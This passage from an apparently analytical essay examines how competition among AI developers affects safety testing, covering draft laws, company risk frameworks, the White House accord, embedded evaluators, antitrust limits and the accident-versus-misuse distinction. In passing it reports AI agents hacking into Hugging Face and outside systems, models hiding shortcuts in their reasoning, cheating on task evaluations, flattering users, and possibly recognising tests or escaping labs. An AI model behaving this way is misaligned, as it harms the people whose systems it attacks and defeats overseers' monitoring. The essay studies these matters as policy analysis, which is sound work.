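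Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, so a company's support for regulation is weak evidence that the regulation is strict. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

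Foreign competition can also limit how much a testing law reduces risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a Trump administration intent on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing rules it considers burdensome. In the two-developer game, the worry about foreign rivals is justified when a rival that skips the test is likely to win. If one developer must test and such a rival wins 80% of the time, the law lowers the risk of disaster only from 10% to 8.4%. If the rival is far enough behind to win just 5% of the time, the risk falls to 2.4%, close to the 2% that a worldwide rule would achieve.

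So the objection is strong only when rivals are close. A developer with a six-month lead would lose about 15% of it by waiting four weeks. Domestic laws can also cover some foreign companies. The RAISE Act, for example, applies to models that anyone deploys in New York. But domestic laws can't cover a model that a foreign company uses only in its own country.

### How far medicines are a good comparison

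Medicines show that compulsory testing can work in a competitive industry. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug its maker had not tested for toxicity, killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Today only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Many of the others fail because they don't work well enough rather than because they are dangerous, but the trials clearly affect what companies sell.

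The rules also have drawbacks. Sam Peltzman, the economist who questioned seatbelts, argued in 1973 that stricter American rules from 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them much better. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Trials also still miss rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, by the same rule that evaluators use for AI.

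Drug companies can wait for trials to finish partly because patents stop rivals from copying the drug and selling it first. An AI developer that waits has no such protection. A pill also contains the same substance years after its approval, while an AI developer may change its model's training, instructions or tools within weeks.

The comparison with drugs is weakest for the most serious accidents. An AI system might recognise that it is being tested or break out of the laboratory, which a drug can't do. A drug's side effects also usually appear one patient at a time, so regulators can withdraw it before it harms everyone who might have taken it, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen before they could act.

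### Tests that a law can require

Drug regulators can also rely on decades of research into how to run a trial and what to measure, while AI regulators have much less research to draw on. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, points out that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with safeguards for each, while AI has no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous. Without one, it argues, regulators can't set requirements and examiners can't enforce them. It proposes that federal agencies publish a common scale within six months.

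Suppose a law required a licence for any model that could complete half of the software tasks that take a person 40 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below that limit if cheating counts as failure and above it if cheating counts as success, so whether OpenAI needed a licence would depend on how cheating was scored.

A law can also require a lot of testing that still misses the fault. For example, running OpenAI's existing tests for longer would probably not have caught the flattery in its GPT-4o update. Requiring the wrong measurement could even make models more dangerous. A limit on how often a model's reasoning mentions shortcuts could lead every developer to repeat Google's accident and end up with more hidden shortcuts.

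Research that improves a test makes a law requiring that test more valuable. Suppose a test prevents 20% of accidents where developers use it, half of developers use it, and nobody takes more risk as a result. Accidents fall by 10%, and a law that makes every developer use the test would raise the reduction to 20%. If researchers improve the test so that it prevents 80% of accidents, the same law would raise the reduction from 40% to 80%, a gain four times as large.

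## Agreements and shared standards among developers

Developers can try to restrain each other without waiting for a law, each testing its models because it expects its rivals to do the same. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make this cooperation more likely. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of their paper, explains that companies can cooperate in this sense while still competing, as long as they take appropriate precautions.

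### Five factors that help rivals cooperate

- High trust means that each developer expects its rivals to be careful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which let each company look for faults the other had missed.
- Shared upside is what all developers gain if all of them are careful. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that no single team could explore every useful test, so companies can find more faults by comparing notes.
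- Low exposure means that a careful developer loses little if a rival is careless. If a government kept untested models off its market, a careful developer would lose no customers there to a careless one.
- Low advantage means that a careless developer gains little over a careful one. Cutting a ten-week safety test to one week shrinks the head start a company gets by skipping it.
- Shared downside means that everyone suffers if nobody is careful. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the head of Anthropic, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

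Four of the factors correspond to payoffs in the two-developer game. The shared upside is the 49 that each developer gets if both test, and the shared downside is the 45 that each gets if both skip. Exposure is the risk of getting 19.6 by testing alone, and advantage is the chance of getting 72 by skipping alone.

Trust is a developer's estimate of how likely its rival is to test. The less a developer would lose in a disaster, the more trust it needs to justify testing. If each developer would lose 400 on top of the prize, a developer should test only if it is at least 88% sure that its rival will. If each would lose 800 on top of the prize, it needs to be only 31% sure.

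After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies cooperated because they shared the downside. They created and funded a private regulator, INPO, to evaluate their plants and share the results within the industry. But INPO came after the accident, and it works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first isn't always an advantage. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and may know more about what customers and regulators want. Where that is true, developers already have less reason to cut back on safety.

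### What the companies' own frameworks promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy for managing severe risks from their models. At least one version of each policy has made some precautions depend on what rivals do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) |
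| What it assesses | Whether a model has "High" or "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | The overall risk from the company's models, in regular public reports | Whether a model has reached a "critical capability level" for misuse, AI research or deception |
| Main precautions | Safeguards before release, and during development at the Critical level | A public safety roadmap and outside review of some reports | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release |
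| If rivals are less careful | May relax its requirements, under four conditions | No promise to pause alone | May not adopt some precautions |

OpenAI says in its clause that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

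Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. The company points out that some precautions do much less good unless the whole industry takes them, and says its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

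In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Its new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be as careful as its lead allows. But the company has promised least for a close race, when the danger is greatest.

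By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Outsiders can't check what the company's leaders believe, but they could have checked, at least partly, whether Anthropic had met the condition in its 2023 policy, because that policy named dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one required.

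### For and against conditional promises

The companies argue that a careful developer achieves little by stopping while others continue. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Tan's argument about shared catastrophes supports their case.

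A conditional promise can also discourage rivals from cutting safety. If a company knows that others will cut safety too, it expects a smaller head start from doing so. Developers in a repeated race restrain each other this way. OpenAI's clause is a weak threat, however, because the company promises to stay more careful than the rival it is responding to.

The case against these clauses is that a second careless developer usually adds danger. Suppose each of two models independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 2% chance with them. If one developer drops its safeguards, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 4% to about 12%. If the other follows, it rises to 19%, so the second decision adds almost as much risk as the first.

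The company also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, often with little information and a financial incentive to decide they aren't. If two companies have such clauses, each could relax its safeguards because it wrongly believed the other already had. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment would at least let others challenge the decision.

These clauses are therefore easiest to defend for precautions that work only if everyone takes them. For example, guarding a model's weights against theft achieves less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another company. The clauses are harder to defend for accidents, since a company that monitors its own agents prevents attacks by them whatever its rivals do.

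### Calls to slow down in September 2026

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed turning the companies' voluntary frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime. He believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

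Pachocki also argues for speed in the same essay. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. Later, he says, they will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents and invent new kinds of protection. He warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Kahn calls the argument circular because Pachocki proposes building more powerful AI to deal with the dangers of powerful AI.

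The two positions conflict less if defenders can do most of the urgent work with existing models. A company could use its current model to find security flaws while it delayed training the next one. The case for speed is strongest if someone else is about to build a more dangerous model, so an agreement that slowed rivals too would weaken that case.

Competition also shapes OpenAI's research. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because he sees this as the only way to remain at the frontier, but he doesn't think researchers as a group should greatly speed up AI research. His position is close to that of a developer in the prisoner's dilemma, though an executive may also find it convenient to blame the race for his company's choice.

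Amodei published his proposal days later. He wanted evaluators inside every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the speed of development among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. The steps could overlap. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, provided companies used the time to work on alignment.

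A slowdown can vary in length. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described it as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she thought OpenAI's pause in August could be a guide for handling later safety concerns.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit that held every company to the same pace could help the leader stay ahead. That is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the limit, but it isn't an argument against having one.

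### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls and audits that it says companies should establish:

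1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or otherwise entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

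Each layer checks the ones before it, which could have helped with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had monitors but hadn't applied them to its hacking tests, and an internal team or outside auditor could have pointed this out. But the accord doesn't specify how long a test should last, how much an auditor should see, or what level of risk is too high.

The voluntary White House AI safety accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, so some of the promises may have changed little.

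It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it can lower the risk but doesn't slow the race.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, says the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team isn't enough unless someone can make the company's leaders listen to it. The accord gives this job to the board committee, whose members the company also chooses.

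### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Amodei promised such access in September. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the plan would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

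Anthropic began by hosting a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and workspace but kept the right to redact certain sensitive findings. It used that right on METR's November assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

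OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table also includes METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six staff, employee-like access, company may redact |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls | Six staff for four months, limited access to employees |
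| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These arrangements give outsiders much more than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should learn when a lack of access kept Apollo from answering a question.

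But OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

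These restrictions matter because employees can tell evaluators what to look for. A model's records may show that an agent misbehaved without showing that staff noticed and let the test continue, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. An employee who knows about such a decision may not want to ask the company for permission before discussing it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks the programme looks like a retreat from Altman's promise. He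 notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for much less, and didn't mention the earlier promise.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A company can reasonably try out such access before widening it, and the programme was less than three weeks old at the start of December.

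Paying for independent evaluation is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work, and says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the field. An evaluator that hopes for more business from an AI company has a reason to judge it leniently, even without owning shares in it.

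### Agreements that antitrust law may forbid

Competition law limits what rivals can promise each other. Companies can usually share safety research or agree on a common way to measure their models' hacking ability. An agreement to release models less often, or to spend less on making them more capable, is legally much riskier, because cartels also work by limiting what their members produce.

Courts may strike down such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected this defence.

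Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver in the United States and that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe. European Union rules generally leave companies to judge for themselves whether an agreement does enough good to be exempt, and they risk a fine if they are wrong.

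Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption before addressing safety. This is true of measures a company can decide on alone, such as testing for longer or giving evaluators access, but not of an agreement among companies to limit the pace of development. A company that fears falling behind needs that promise from its rivals more than any other.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements that hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler. The carmakers had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, and agreed not to compete on it. AI companies could misuse a safety standard in the same way, by agreeing to do no more than it requires.

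A government could solve the legal problem by setting the limit itself, since companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal. It could also grant a narrow waiver that allowed agreements on testing periods, for example, but not on prices or customers.

Good practices can spread without any agreement. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, though Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators fits it. The weaker programme that followed suggests that rivals may be quicker to announce a practice than to adopt it.

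### How a rival could check

Even a legal agreement won't hold if companies can break it secretly. In the repeated two-developer race, each developer keeps testing if it expects at least six or so more races and its rival always finds out about a skipped test. If the rival finds out half the time, each developer has to expect about 12 more races, and if it finds out one time in ten, about 58. With a major model every two months, 58 races would take almost ten years.

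Embedded evaluators could make discovery more likely, and Amodei considers them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. To verify a minimum testing period, the evaluators need to know when each checkpoint was ready and who used it before the tests ended. To verify a speed limit, they need records of how the company uses its computers and enough expertise to recognise capability research labelled as something else.

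Evaluators need more than access to the model to check whether a developer is keeping an agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Evaluators also have to keep watching for as long as the agreement lasts, because a four-month pilot can only show how a company behaved during those months.

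If companies opened their records to each other, the details that prove one company is going slowly could help a rival go faster. Exchanging research plans could also break antitrust law. A neutral evaluator could instead report only whether each company had kept to the limit. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply one standard to both if they gave it similar access. Each company would then have to trust METR's judgement about the other's evidence without seeing it.

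All six signatories of the accord are American. Unless other developers slow down too, the signatories can slow down together only as far as their lead allows. ABC News reports that Amodei thought the most feasible agreement between governments was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought getting rivals to test models before release would be harder, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. Companies therefore most need their governments' help to agree on a limit to self-improvement, which would do the most to slow the race.

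## Whether calling a risk an accident still points to a technical remedy

The habit of sending accidents to engineers rests on a short argument:

1. Accidents are failures of systems.
2. Engineering fixes failures of systems.
3. So accidents call for engineers.

The claim that engineering fixes failures could mean that engineers can fix them or that they will. Competition undermines only the second reading. Two racing developers who both skip a useful test could still run it, but the race leads them not to. The conclusion that accidents call for a technical remedy is also ambiguous. It may mean that preventing accidents requires engineers, which can be true in any market, or that engineers alone are enough, which is false if their employers won't give them the time.

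The claim that accidents are failures of systems has a weakness unrelated to rivals. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. In one of their examples, a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same condition, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. The model hadn't malfunctioned. Kroll and colleagues count the people who chose what to predict as part of the system, which can save the claim. But then fixing the system includes changing incentives and management, which is more than engineers usually do.

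### Known side effects

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to both labels. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.) He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident", he wrote in the comments. Calling it misuse makes it sound like the work of a supervillain, but he thinks most of the people involved are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

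Others also expect developers to take such risks knowingly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that some developers may knowingly risk even their own deaths, for example when competition is especially intense. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought market forces would probably push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". These are predictions, and the public record of AI accidents rarely shows what managers knew.

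In a comment on Whittlestone's post about structural risk, Krueger suggested using a legal scale of blame instead. The last column of the table adds the remedy that seems to fit each level.

| Legal term | What the person responsible knew | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Restrict access, punish |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow, but had another aim | A rule or penalty |
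| Recklessness | Knew the harm might follow | A rule or penalty, or a cheaper safeguard |
| Negligence | Should have known it might follow | A duty to look, and tests to look with |
| Accident | Couldn't have been expected to know | Research |

The usual definition of an AI accident, harm from behaviour that nobody intended, can cover every row except the first. Research is the obvious remedy only in the last row. Uber had caught its operators using their phones and still had them work alone in its test cars, which looks like recklessness or negligence. More research into how cars recognise pedestrians would not have changed that decision.

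The scale is therefore a better guide to remedies than the word "accident", but using it requires evidence of what people knew. That evidence usually appears after the harm, if at all, so the scale is little help to someone deciding today which research to fund.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident", replying that it seems to invite blame when a product goes wrong. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and they blame Boeing. "Structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

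The Boeing case supports Shah on remedies as well as blame. The 737 MAX fleet was grounded for well over a year, so the word "accident" clearly didn't lead everyone to leave the matter to Boeing's engineers. But aviation has investigators and regulators whose job is to respond to accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the published investigations came from the two companies and two research groups, none of which had a regulator's power to order the agents out of service. Krueger's worry has more force where no such regulator exists.

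Part of the dispute is only about what the word suggests. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Krueger's post, noted that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. He asked whether Krueger would still object if writers replaced "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people running the AI hadn't specifically intended. Krueger said he would, partly because people often talk about accidents as if nobody could have foreseen them.

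Krueger mainly objected to treating accidents and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed on this point. Byrnes imagined two countries whose AI systems fight a war and wipe out humanity in the crossfire. Each side only wanted its AI to help it win, and he would call the result neither an accident nor misuse.

### Incentives behind accidents and misuse

Whittlestone and Sam Clarke treat structure as a possible cause of both accidents and misuse. Their example of an accident is the Uber crash. For misuse, they suggest that researchers who need publications and a good reputation may spread language models that other people use for mass misinformation. Incentives can also do harm without incompetence or malice, as when well-meaning organisations gradually hand control to AI systems because they can't compete otherwise.

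They argue that if structure is a way of looking at any risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. It is better to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. Krueger recommended their post as a primer while claiming that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of claim they warn against.

Treating competition as a separate category can also lead to double counting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores the risks from misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition separately, but cautions that anyone who combines the scores must allow for overlap. If competition leads a company to skip a test and its misaligned model then causes a disaster, the disaster could count under both misalignment and competition.

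*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in other publications, records who causes each risk and whether they mean to. It consistently attributes misuse risks to people acting on purpose, but its entries on competition are spread over six combinations of cause and intent, the most common of which accounts for only 38% of those entries.

Clarke later wrote, replying to Krueger in the comments on the post, that the categories seemed mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Clarke thought things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three. One could call a harm an accident if it is "mostly" due to incompetence, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

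### A blackout with six places to prevent it

One way to repair the mapping from labels to remedies is to use the label only for the immediate cause, and to look for remedies anywhere in the chain of causes. Such labelling is feasible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, records whether each harm came from intended use or misuse and, separately, where it arose, and neither label implies a particular remedy.

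Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a chain of events that fits both accidents and misuse. Someone develops an AI system, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, considers earlier causes, such as a race that leads a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly.

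Shah and colleagues give a simple example of a mistake. An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. Suppose two companies had been competing to supply the agent, and the winner had dropped a four-week test to be ready by summer. The table shows the stages of this imaginary accident, from the competition to the power cut.

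| Link | What went wrong | Possible remedy | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The electricity company promised the contract to whichever developer was ready first | The same minimum test for every bidder | Energy regulator or electricity company |
| Development | The developer never tested the agent with out-of-date maintenance records | Run the test, and train the agent to query old records | Developer and outside researchers |
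| Release | The agent controlled the live grid from its first day | Let it only advise human operators for the first year | Developer or electricity company |
| Use | Nothing checked the agent's commands | A shield that blocks dangerous commands | Electricity company, or a regulator that requires one |
| Initial harm | The line overheated and burned out | A switch that disconnects an overheating line | Grid engineers |
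| Wider effects | Other lines overloaded, and homes lost power for nine hours | Spare capacity, backup power and a repair plan | Electricity companies, hospitals and government |

Almost every remedy in the table needs engineers, including the common test, since someone has to decide what it should contain. The design details also matter, because a shield that checked commands only against the line's normal limit might let the fatal one through. A line in poor condition can fail below that limit, so the shield would need its own source of information, such as a sensor that measures the line's temperature.

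But only the developers are racing. If the electricity company has no local competitor, it can install the sensor and shield without losing customers to a less careful rival. Suppose the shield would prevent 90% of such blackouts and the developer's test would prevent 60%, independently of each other. A law that forces the developer to test would then raise the share of blackouts prevented from 90% to 96% with the shield, and from zero to 60% without it. So a technical remedy can work even if the race is unregulated, as long as someone outside the race can install it.

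Accidents inside a frontier developer are harder to prevent this way. A single company, racing its competitors, controls the training, the tests, the monitors and the decision to use the model. Outsiders may not know the model exists, and although they can protect their own computers, they can't add safeguards to the company's agent.

Remedies at the end of the chain also have an incentive problem. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how institutions would coordinate a response when prevention fails. The benefits of preparing are spread widely, while the costs fall on a few. In the blackout, for example, spare capacity would help everyone on the grid, but the company that built it might have to pay for it alone.

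### Limits of the chain

Kilian warns that causes can also form feedback loops, in which the effects of one event help to cause the next. After the blackout, the electricity company might rush to switch to the other developer's agent, which could be even less tested. A table with one row for each link in a chain of causes would not show this.

More systematic methods can help find such causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA, a form of hazard analysis that examines how the parts of a system, including people and organisations, control one another. It cites a study in which STPA, applied to an AI system, identified causes that less structured methods might miss.

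Naming the immediate cause can also lead people to blame whoever was nearest. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for a larger system's failure. The repair works only if investigators keep looking for other causes after finding the immediate one.

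A list of remedies also doesn't show which ones companies will adopt without outside pressure. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a company can bind itself when reliability serves its long-term interests. At large technology companies, for example, managers agree in advance to delay new features if an online service has failed too often. Kroll and colleagues argue that the obligation has to come from outside when safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company.

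### What the label still tells researchers and funders

The best defence of the simple mapping is that different risks need different expertise. If one request in ten million makes an AI agent delete a customer's files, and customers send a million requests a day, this happens about once every ten days. But an attacker who discovers the request can send it as often as the system allows. Engineers trying to prevent accidents can concentrate on making the fault rarer in ordinary use, while those trying to prevent misuse have to assume that someone is looking for it. A funder who knows which problem a project addresses can choose better researchers and tests.

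Shah and colleagues group risks for this reason, but they call technical solutions only half of the picture and warn that their groups are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They reserve the term "structural" for harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. The blackout is not structural by that test, because one good shield would have stopped it. This is a sensible way to identify a missing safeguard, but it doesn't explain why nobody had installed it.

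Institutional remedies also depend on technical work, since a law can't usefully require a test that nobody knows how to build. Shah and colleagues add that techniques for aligning models would let governments regulate those models using loosely worded standards.

Calling a risk an accident therefore still helps identify the expertise needed to address it. But it doesn't mean that developers will use what the experts produce, or that regulators can be left out. For the most powerful future systems, even that expertise may not be enough. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because he thinks other measures can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, preventing the disaster he fears requires a treaty, even though that disaster would be an accident in the usual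 sense.

For most other accidents, a funder can ask whether a good enough safeguard already exists. If it doesn't, the funder should start with research. If it does, the funder should find out who didn't use it and what they would have lost by using it. Technical work may still help in that case, because a test that takes one week instead of ten is easier for a regulator to require and for a company racing its competitors to accept.
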